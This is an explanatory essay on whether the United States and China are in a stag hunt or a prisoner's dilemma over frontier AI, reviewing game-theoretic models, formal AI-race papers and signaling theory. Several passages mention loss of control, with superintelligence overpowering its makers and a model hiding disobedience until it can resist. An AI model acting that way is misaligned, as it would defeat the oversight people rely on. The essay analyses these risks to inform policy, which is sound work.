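# Whether the United States and China Prefer Joint AI Restraint to a Unilateral Lead

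## The ranking that separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The technology could strengthen both countries economically and militarily. Many researchers warn that it also poses dangers to both, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The usual objection to proposals that both governments hold back is that each would rather win.

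Whether that reply is right depends on what each government would prefer to do if it were certain that the other would stop some AI activity. It could stop too, or carry on alone and take the lead. If both Washington and Beijing would stop, the main obstacle to an agreement is doubt about the other side, which inspectors and treaties can reduce. If either would carry on, no amount of certainty about its rival will make it stop. The first case is called a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

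### Four outcomes and two tables

Give each government two options, to hold back or to race. From the point of view of one of them, there are four possible outcomes:

- Joint restraint (R): both governments hold back on the AI activity in question.
- Unilateral lead (T): this government races while the other holds back.
- Mutual race (P): both race, even if one of them is ahead.
- Exploited restraint (S): this government holds back while the other races.

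The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the conventional letters as reward (R), temptation (T), punishment (P) and "sucker" payoff (S). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks T over R over P over S. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. The table below shows the game for two governments, with illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and the American payoff first in each cell.

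| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

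In a stag hunt, each side ranks mutual cooperation (R) first and cooperating alone (S) last. In Rousseau's story, hunters who work together can take a stag, but any one of them can leave his post to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than a share of the stag, and the others then go hungry.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

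The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each government ranks joint restraint above a unilateral lead. Its best reply is therefore to hold back if its rival holds back, but still to race if its rival races. This gives the game two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a mutual race, and both governments prefer joint restraint.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the usual reference for applying these games to states. Jervis applies the hunters' ranking to armaments. A state's first choice is for everyone to disarm, its second is to keep its arms while others disarm, its third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and its last is to be disarmed among armed rivals. He argues that states may all share a first choice and still fail to reach it, because no authority above them can enforce a promise.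 A hunter may suspect that a companion misunderstands the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. If he says so, the others have more reason to expect him to leave, and so more reason to leave themselves.

The two governments are in a stag hunt only if both rank joint restraint above a unilateral lead. Suppose China ranks joint restraint first and the United States ranks a unilateral lead first. The United States then races whatever China does. If China knows this, its only choices are a mutual race and restraint that the United States exploits, so it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this mixed case as a variety of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides defect as long as each knows the other's ranking. The case for optimism therefore needs evidence that both governments prefer joint restraint.

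### How sure a government has to be

Governments rarely know what a rival will do. Let q be the probability that a government assigns to its rival holding back. If it holds back too, it gets R with probability q and S the rest of the time; if it races, it gets T or P with the same odds. It does better to hold back only if

$$qR + (1-q)S > qT + (1-q)P.$$

With the stag hunt payoffs, this becomes 4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), which is true when q is above 2/3. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it becomes 3q > 4q + 2(1 − q), which is never true because q would have to be above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

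The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, so any four numbers in that order would give it. The figure of two thirds is more fragile. Rearranging the inequality for the stag hunt gives

$$q > \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}.$$

P − S is what a government loses if it alone shows restraint. R − T is what it gains by joining a restrained rival instead of exploiting it. The ranking guarantees that restraint becomes the better choice at some point where the rival's restraint is likely but less than certain, and the sizes of these two gaps determine how likely it must be. In the table above the gaps are 2 and 1, so a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint will race. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" when T + P is larger than R + S, as it is here (5 against 4).

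Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation, a very low S, did more than anything else to keep states from cooperating. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. Jervis's nuclear example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates held that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." If S is 1 for the opponents and −8 for the advocates, and the rest of the stag hunt table is unchanged, the opponents should favour restraint once they think the chance of Soviet restraint is better than even, while the advocates should favour it only if they are more than 90% sure. The two camps could therefore have given opposite advice even if both preferred joint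 restraint to a unilateral lead.

A race between two governments is therefore compatible with either table. They may be racing because each wants the lead, or because each is afraid of being the only one to stop. To tell which, an observer has to infer each government's ranking from other things it says and does.

### Deadlock and chicken

In deadlock, a government prefers the race (P) to joint restraint (R), so it would refuse an agreement even if compliance were certain. The usual full ordering is T over P over R over S, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*. One government with this ranking is enough to rule out a bargain. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two sides failed to realise a common interest, since there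 may be none. The warning applies to AI, where analysts may too readily assume that both governments want a way out of the race and lack only the means.

Chicken has the ordering T over R over S over P, so the mutual race is the worst result of all, like a collision between two drivers heading straight for each other. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 in that order, the decision rule reverses, and a government holds back only if q is *below* 2/3, when it thinks the rival is likely enough to race. Each side then has a reason to look immovable, and Jervis lists some ways to do so, such as binding oneself in advance or pretending not to understand the danger. A worse P makes holding back more attractive, but if P falls below S, it also makes the threat to race more effective against a frightened opponent. Understanding how bad a race would be may therefore not lead governments to restrain themselves,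 as many people hope it will.

Scholars of arms races have long asked which of the four games fits a given rivalry. *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* (Lichbach 1990) models all four as possible forms of an arms rivalry. There is no special reason to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the default.

### What each ranking means for policy

In a stag hunt, the task is to raise q. Governments can do this partly through assurance, by stating their intentions and acting in ways that make them believable. Verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement, can raise q further. Jervis argued that when each side is ready to cooperate if the other will, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later trouble. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each step shows whether the other side has kept its word, and a betrayal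 does little damage. Governments can also raise S. If a state can survive having its restraint exploited, it can wait to see what its rival does before it moves. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts even argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable opponent would have less to fear from cooperating.

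Cooperation is still hard in a stag hunt because a country's ranking can change over time or with a new government. Jervis pointed out that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side won't develop aggressive intentions later, and that leaders cannot bind their successors.

The same tools are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, the advantage of racing over holding back is 2 − q, which shrinks from 2 to 1 as a government becomes more certain of its rival's restraint but never reaches zero. Restraint therefore requires either different payoffs or governments that give weight to the future. A penalty worth more than 1 on any government that races while the other holds back would push T below R and turn the table into a stag hunt. Oye mentions a mild version, publicising an agreement so that breaking it carries a larger penalty. Verification is still necessary,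 but here its purpose is to detect breaches so that they can be punished.

Repetition can do the work of a penalty. Suppose the two governments face the same choice year after year, and each will race forever once the other has raced. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − w). Racing now is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + wP/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when

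$$w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

which is 1/2 with the payoffs in the table. The arithmetic assumes that the game really does repeat. Oye stresses that each round must leave the payoffs of later rounds roughly as they were. Yearly military budgets fit that description fairly well. A surprise attack does not, because a successful one changes what the victim can do afterwards. Whether a lead in AI would be closer to a budget or to a surprise attack is one of the assumptions on which formal models of an AI race differ.

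In deadlock, even a perfectly verified treaty would deliver R, which at least one government likes less than what it already has. That government has no reason to agree unless it comes to see the payoffs differently. Diplomats sometimes try to bring about that change. In Oye's example, American negotiators in the first round of strategic arms talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

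### Being ahead in a race is not a unilateral lead

Discussions of AI often use "winning" for two different outcomes. One is a unilateral lead, T, which exists only if the rival holds back. The other is an uneven form of P, in which both governments race and one is ahead. Jervis makes the same distinction in his ranking for armaments, where the second-best outcome is to stay armed while others are *disarmed*, and any arms competition falls under the third.

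The mutual race can be split into P+, for the government that is ahead, and P−, for the one behind. Practically every government prefers P+ to P−, whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because if there must be a race it would like to lead it. "We must stay ahead" expresses this preference and does not by itself show whether the speaker prefers T to R. To learn that, one would have to know what the speaker would do if the other side stopped.

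The split also shows how a government's confidence that it will lead can change the game. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and with P+ valued at 3.5 and P− at 0.5, the race is worth 2 at even odds of leading, as in the table. If a government puts its chance of leading above five in six, the race is worth more than 3, and it prefers racing to joint restraint. The game is then deadlock for that government, even though it values each outcome as before. A government with the stag hunt ranking prefers joint restraint however confident it is, as long as it values leading a two-sided race no more than racing alone, because it already ranks joint restraint above racing alone.

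Officials can also leave out an outcome altogether. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, which compared the results if only Britain built a line to Seistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, but it would be far worse off if Russia alone built, so the memorandum favored building. It left out the case in which neither built, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. Yet the memorandum's description of what would happen if both built implied that joint restraint was better for Britain than the race. A speech that compares American leadership in AI only with Chinese leadership also leaves out joint restraint.

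### Restraint from what?

In the tables, "hold back" is a single act, but in AI it may mean almost anything from keeping people in charge of nuclear launch decisions to halting the training of frontier models. A ranking therefore holds only for a specific restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. In its example, building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its opponent. The lone builder ends with 1 and its opponent with −2. If both build, each gets −1, and if neither does, each gets 0. These payoffs make building a prisoner's dilemma. But the decision whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt under mutual assured destruction and a few further assumptions, so the same two countries with the same weapons can be in both games at once.

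Washington or Beijing might likewise see no advantage in being the only one to hand launch decisions to software, but a large one in being the only one to keep training more capable models. The terms also matter, because a halt freezes the gap that exists when it begins, and the country ahead may rank that outcome quite differently from the country behind.

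## What formal models assume about the value of winning

Researchers who have built formal models of the race for advanced AI disagree about which game the two governments are playing. Some get a stag hunt, some a prisoner's dilemma, and some either one, depending on the payoffs they assume. The disagreement comes almost entirely from how they value each outcome, and most importantly from how they value a unilateral lead compared with joint restraint, because those values determine the game.

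### How dangerous racing has to be

Most of the models contain some version of the same comparison. Suppose that a government racing alone wins something worth V unless it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p and costs D. Joint restraint is worth r. A unilateral lead is then worth

$$T = (1-p)V - pD,$$

and the government prefers joint restraint when

$$p > \frac{V-r}{V+D}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that winning without a catastrophe has a value V of 10 and joint restraint has a value r of 4. If a catastrophe has a value of −90, joint restraint is better once the probability of catastrophe from racing exceeds 6%. If a catastrophe has a value of −10, the threshold is 30%. Two governments could therefore agree that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and still rank the outcomes differently, because one that values catastrophe at −90 would prefer joint restraint,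 while one that values it at −10 would prefer to race. Any danger that remains under joint restraint lowers r, so the comparison depends on the danger that racing adds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets r to zero because nothing happens if nobody builds. The threshold is then V/(V + D), which is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post treats nine times as conservative, since catastrophe here means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Setting r to zero works against the post's conclusion, because most governments would see some value in keeping today's AI and balance of power, and a higher r lowers the threshold.

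The payoff from losing the race does not appear in the formula because it affects exploited restraint and the mutual race, but neither joint restraint nor a unilateral lead. So even if a Chinese victory would be intolerable, that can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more certain a government must be of its rival's restraint before holding back. In the example with D at 90, suppose racing carries a 10% risk and each side is equally likely to win a mutual race. The government should then hold back if it is more than 53% sure of its rival's restraint when a safe loss is worth 0, but it needs to be 69% sure when a safe loss is worth −10.

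### Katzke and Futerman's self-defeating victory

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-known case for modeling the choice as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The United States and a rival, chiefly China, each choose whether to pursue superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Advocates of an American race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, hold that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both claims without argument and try to show that these claims imply racing is a mistake.

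Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and only if it defeated nuclear deterrence. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw a superintelligence project coming would regard it as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, betting that a limited strike would not lead to all-out war. A rival that did not understand superintelligence would not attack, but then there would be no race. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, though this seems unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Espionage could also erase the lead, and a rival that could not steal the research would have more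 reason to attack.

A state that won the race would still have to control the system it had built. A system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its makers, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had gained over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

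Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for a unilateral lead, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for exploited restraint. (Their table matches their text only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low only because exploited restraint is hardly worse than a mutual race. If exploited restraint is worth −20 and nothing else changes, the government needs to be 72% sure that its rival will hold back.

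Katzke and Futerman's model is a stag hunt more because of what they assume states want than because of the three dangers. They adopt defensive realism, the theory that states seek survival and security and do not pursue dominance for its own sake. Under that theory, winning gives a state nothing that a safe peace would not, so V is about equal to r. The threshold then falls to nearly zero, and almost any danger is enough to produce a stag hunt.

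In an example from one formal model, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It counts Chinese superintelligence as a total loss, whether or not China can control it, so it builds. If it were certain that China would not build, it would stop. A government that wanted to be dominant, for wealth or prestige or to spread its political system, might carry on even then, because it would value winning (V) well above joint restraint (r) and would stop only if the dangers outweighed the difference. Concentrated power is similarly ambiguous, because it harms a country's citizens but perhaps not a leader who expects to be one of the people in control.

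### Two models in which restraint still has a winner

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a different kind of joint restraint, in which both countries keep racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but more slowly. The report defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first whatever they choose.

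The first country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The two outcomes that matter are

$$R = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad T = (1-x)A + xB - c.$$

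A unilateral lead is better than joint restraint when

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)(A-B) > c.$$

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If this is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, the game is a stag hunt only if the shared cost exceeds 2. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. The model also rules out deadlock, because a mutual race gives each country the same even odds of coming first as joint restraint but adds the cost c.

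They then let the countries choose a speed once and keep to it over many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Let n be the chance that a round passes without AGI. In such a round, each country earns b if both are on the baseline path, while a country that accelerates alone earns a. Joint restraint is stable if

$$\frac{1-n}{n}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)(A-B)-c\right] < b-a.$$

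When AGI is probably far off, n is close to 1 and the returns before it arrives matter most. Abraham and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier if the baseline path yields higher returns during that period, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will. A country that accelerates may well sell more AI products, and in that case c has to exceed the temptation to race by a margin that grows as AGI gets more distant. The repeated game also ends when AGI arrives, after which nobody can punish a breach.

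*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows one side to win after both have held back. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven researchers who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides lose C. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is 15% if it raced and zero if it paused.

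Racing also makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the two countries are equally capable and h is the risk from racing, a country facing a rival that pauses should pause too when

$$C > \frac{W}{2h}\left(1-e^{-h/\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for two equal countries and a 15% risk:

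| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. More uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

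The thresholds diverge when one country is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner's lead is big enough to give it a 95% chance of winning if both pause. The frontrunner then pauses however little harm a catastrophe would do, because it has almost nothing to gain from speed. The laggard races unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this severity. If the figure is 5%, the first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Their assumption that a pause removes all risk is more generous to the case for pausing. In both this model and RAND's, restraint is attractive because each country keeps its chance of winning. A halt with no end date would be much less attractive to a frontrunner that expects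 to win.

### Sabotage and preventive war

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, gives the United States and China a harsher choice, between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sabotage. This requires that each government gain more from sabotaging a cooperative rival than from cooperating with it. A government that cared only about its own growth would prefer sabotage only if sabotage made its own economy grow faster.

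Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which helps cooperation in the textbook version. In the last extension, risks such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) build up over time, which can create conditions for cooperation. In terms of the threshold above, p is zero in the first model and rises in the last. But this cooperation supports nonproliferation, and two governments could keep AGI away from everyone else while still racing each other.

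Analysts disagree about how a race would affect the danger of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is concerned about stability during the approach to superintelligence and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. If Kreps is right, the first part of Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker and a unilateral lead looks better. But a smaller danger of preemptive strikes would also remove one source of the instability in Root's game, so it is hard to say whether less fear of a preventive strike would help or hurt the chances of joint restraint.

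### If the prize is smaller

Victory may also be worth less than advocates of racing suppose. Roussel and colleagues credit Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum with important challenges to the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In the illustrative threshold, lowering the value of winning, V, from 10 to 6 reduces the probability of catastrophe above which the government prefers joint restraint. It falls from 6% to about 2% if D is 90, and from 30% to 12.5% if D is 10. If V is below r, the government prefers joint restraint even when there is no risk of catastrophe.

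Changing V, the value of winning, also changes the risk of catastrophe, because Katzke and Futerman derive much of the danger from the same decisive advantage that makes winning valuable. If AI improves gradually and other countries keep up, a rival has less reason to start a war, and engineers have more time to learn how to control each system. The probability and severity of catastrophe then fall along with V, so either joint restraint or a unilateral lead could rank higher. The two countries may still be in an ordinary contest for technological advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe that advantage as the dominant American aim and do not think arms control could stop the contest, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart.

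The value of winning may also differ between the two countries. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on developing frontier models and China on spreading their use. A country that can do well by adopting someone else's AGI has a B close to its A, so it gains little by accelerating. China might then be in a stag hunt while the United States remains in a prisoner's dilemma, which a model with two identical countries cannot represent.

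Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe AI competition as a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They argue that AI is non-rivalrous, meaning that one country's use of a model doesn't leave less of it for others, but that owners can still exclude others from it. Their stag, the reward for cooperating, consists partly of avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat, and partly of shared commercial gains. This reasonably describes trade in AI services, but not military superiority, which two rivals cannot both have. The reward also doesn't include a halt to frontier AI. A government could therefore accept their whole argument and still prefer a unilateral lead.

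### The danger that leaders believe in

These results all concern what a government should prefer if the researchers have described the payoffs correctly. Whether the American or Chinese government does prefer joint restraint depends on the danger its leaders perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that decisions follow perceptions, but their formal model treats the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same perceptions, and list this as a limitation.

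The difference can reverse the ranking of a unilateral lead and joint restraint. In the example with V at 10, r at 4 and D at 90, if the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, a unilateral lead is worth −10, far less than joint restraint. But a government that puts the risk at 3% will value the lead at 7 and, reasoning correctly from that estimate, will race. A rival that knows this will race as well, even if it believes the true figure. Two governments that both believe the true figure can still race if each thinks the other believes 3%.

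Katzke and Futerman reply that states race for superintelligence only if they understand how powerful it would be. A state that understands this, they argue, should also see that a rival might go to war to prevent its development and that its developers might lose control of it. Informed, rational states would therefore come to prefer restraint. Once both states recognised each other as rational, each would expect the other to keep an agreement, and verification would be needed mainly to build initial trust.

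This reply is strong against an advocate of racing who assumes well-informed governments. But real governments could be informed and rational and still not act as it predicts. A test can show that a model breaks into computer networks without showing whether people can control it, because its failure to obey might become visible only once it had the power to resist. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that experts are divided on how hard superintelligence would be to control, so two well-informed governments could listen to different experts. Even if both put the risk at 20%, the one that values D at 90 will want restraint and the one that values it at 10 will want the lead, and neither will be making a mistake. Their views would also have to converge before one of them had finished building superintelligence.

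The reply also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also plays a re-election game every four years, and its short-term decisions may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are at least moving towards restraint. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the international summits and safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls and the order are American. It suggests that concern has grown, but concern can grow without passing the threshold, and none of it shows how a government's fear of catastrophe compares with the value it puts on winning. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the same research group concedes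 that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more benefit than cost in racing. But fear of being the only one to stop could produce the same investment, so the major powers may not see racing that way.

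## How a government's ranking can be inferred from what it says and does

The large sums that the United States and China are spending on chips, data centres and military AI don't reveal whether either government prefers joint restraint to a unilateral lead, because a government may race out of fear of its rival or out of a wish to beat it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both motives predict the same spending, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

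To infer the ranking, an observer needs a situation in which a government that prefers the lead would act differently from one that prefers joint restraint. The best is when a government knows that its rival is holding back. Fear that the rival will exploit its restraint can't explain its choice then, so if it holds back too, it probably prefers joint restraint, and if it carries on, it probably prefers the lead. But rivals rarely hold back, and when one does, the other may suspect it of cheating or expect it to start again soon.

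More often, a government offers to stop if its rival stops. If the offer is sincere, the government must prefer joint restraint to a mutual race. That rules out deadlock, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma has the same preference and might make the same offer, even though it would most like to cheat while its rival kept the agreement. A government may also make an offer that it expects its rival to refuse. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives the example of Open Skies, President Eisenhower's proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Washington stood to gain an intelligence windfall if the Soviets accepted and a propaganda victory if they refused.

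A government's response to a rival's offer is similarly limited evidence of its ranking. Acceptance shows at most that the government prefers joint restraint on those terms to a mutual race, and it may refuse only because it objects to the terms. A counter-offer is often more useful than either response because it shows which terms matter to the government.

A government's spending on verification can also help show whether it prefers joint restraint. Money spent on making itself easier to inspect, before anyone demands it, is better evidence than money spent on inspecting its rival. Any government would like to see inside its rival's data centres, but one that plans to cheat has no reason to pay for tools that would expose its own training runs unless its rival insists on them.

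### Promises that either type would make

Much of the evidence on the United States and China consists of statements, which a government can usually make just as easily whichever ranking it holds. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener should believe such statements anyway. A promise is "self-committing" if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Two friends choosing a restaurant can believe each other, because neither gains by naming one place and going to another. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signaling, because the speaker will want to break it and wants the other side to believe it whether or not it is true.

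The stag hunt is a harder case. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann analysed a version in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag only if more than seven-eighths sure that the partner will too. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the hunter does best by keeping it. But a hunter who has already decided on rabbits also wants the partner to believe it, since hunting rabbits alone yields 8 instead of 7. Hunters would therefore make the promise whichever they plan to hunt. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do."

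The argument also applies to AI. In the stag hunt table for the two governments, a government that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it gains if the rival believes its false promise of restraint and holds back.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a lot in coordinating on the stag. They compare the hunters to two firms that could raise their profits by cutting output together. An invitation to collude isn't self-signaling either, because each firm wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, on the assumption that such talk helps them collude, and experiments generally support that assumption.

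This dispute is about hunters who know each other's payoffs, so they know they are in a stag hunt and only have to coordinate. Washington and Beijing don't know that, so even if Farrell and Rabin are right, talk between them must also reveal what each side prefers. Their position is closer to that of a job applicant in another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, who wants the better-paid post whatever her ability. She will say she is capable either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A government that wants the lead likewise has reason to say it prefers joint restraint.

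A government's boasts about winning the AI race are some evidence that it prefers a lead, because it would gain nothing by alarming a rival it wants to hold back. But leaders also speak to voters, investors and their own officials, and a leader who privately prefers joint restraint may promise victory to please them.

### Acts that cost a pretender more

A costly signal is an act that a government which prefers a unilateral lead would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking.

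Sunk costs work well in a crisis over territory, because a state that cares more about the territory will accept larger ones. They work less well for showing a preference for joint restraint. Suppose that a government could convince its rival to hold back by incurring a sunk cost. With the payoffs in the earlier tables, success would raise the government's payoff from 2 to 4 if it prefers joint restraint. The gain would be the same if it prefers the lead, since it would then keep racing and take the lead. Both types of government would accept the same cost, so accepting it doesn't reveal which type a government is. Tied hands can reveal this, because a penalty for racing against a restrained rival doesn't affect a government that means to stop when its rival stops, but may do considerable harm to one that means to carry on.

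Many acts are expensive and also tie a government's hands. Mobilising troops, for example, takes money, but it also improves a state's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing is possible in models where one act has both effects, but not in models with only one of them. Autocrats can tie their hands too. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* notes that they also face domestic audiences and fear looking weak.

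*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can use costly signals to build trust with states that distrust them, if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model that closely fits the question about AI. Each state knows its own ranking, but not whether its rival prefers joint restraint, as in a stag hunt, or a unilateral lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The states play two rounds, and the stakes in the first are α times those in the second. If α is too low, a state that wants the lead will cooperate at first so that it can betray its rival when more is at stake. If α is too high, even a state that prefers joint restraint is afraid to cooperate. In between, only states that prefer joint restraint cooperate in the first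 round, which reveals their ranking.

The width of that middle range depends on trust. In Yoder and Haynes's tables, each state gets 2 for its favourite outcome, 1 for its second choice, 0 for a mutual race and −1 for exploited restraint. Let t be the probability that the rival prefers joint restraint. A state that wants the lead gives up α by cooperating in the first round, whatever the rival does, and gains 2 in the second if it has fooled a rival that prefers restraint. It won't pretend if α is above 2t. A state that prefers joint restraint must cooperate in the first round to have any chance of joint restraint in the second. If t is below one half, it will take that risk only if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). First-round cooperation is therefore fully convincing when

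$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}.$$

If t is 30%, the first step has to matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the later one. If t is 10%, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. A suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, as Kydd concluded, but deeply suspicious rivals must start small and have little room for error. A step is too small if a government that wants the lead in frontier AI gives up nothing by taking it, as when two governments agree not to do something that neither wanted to do.

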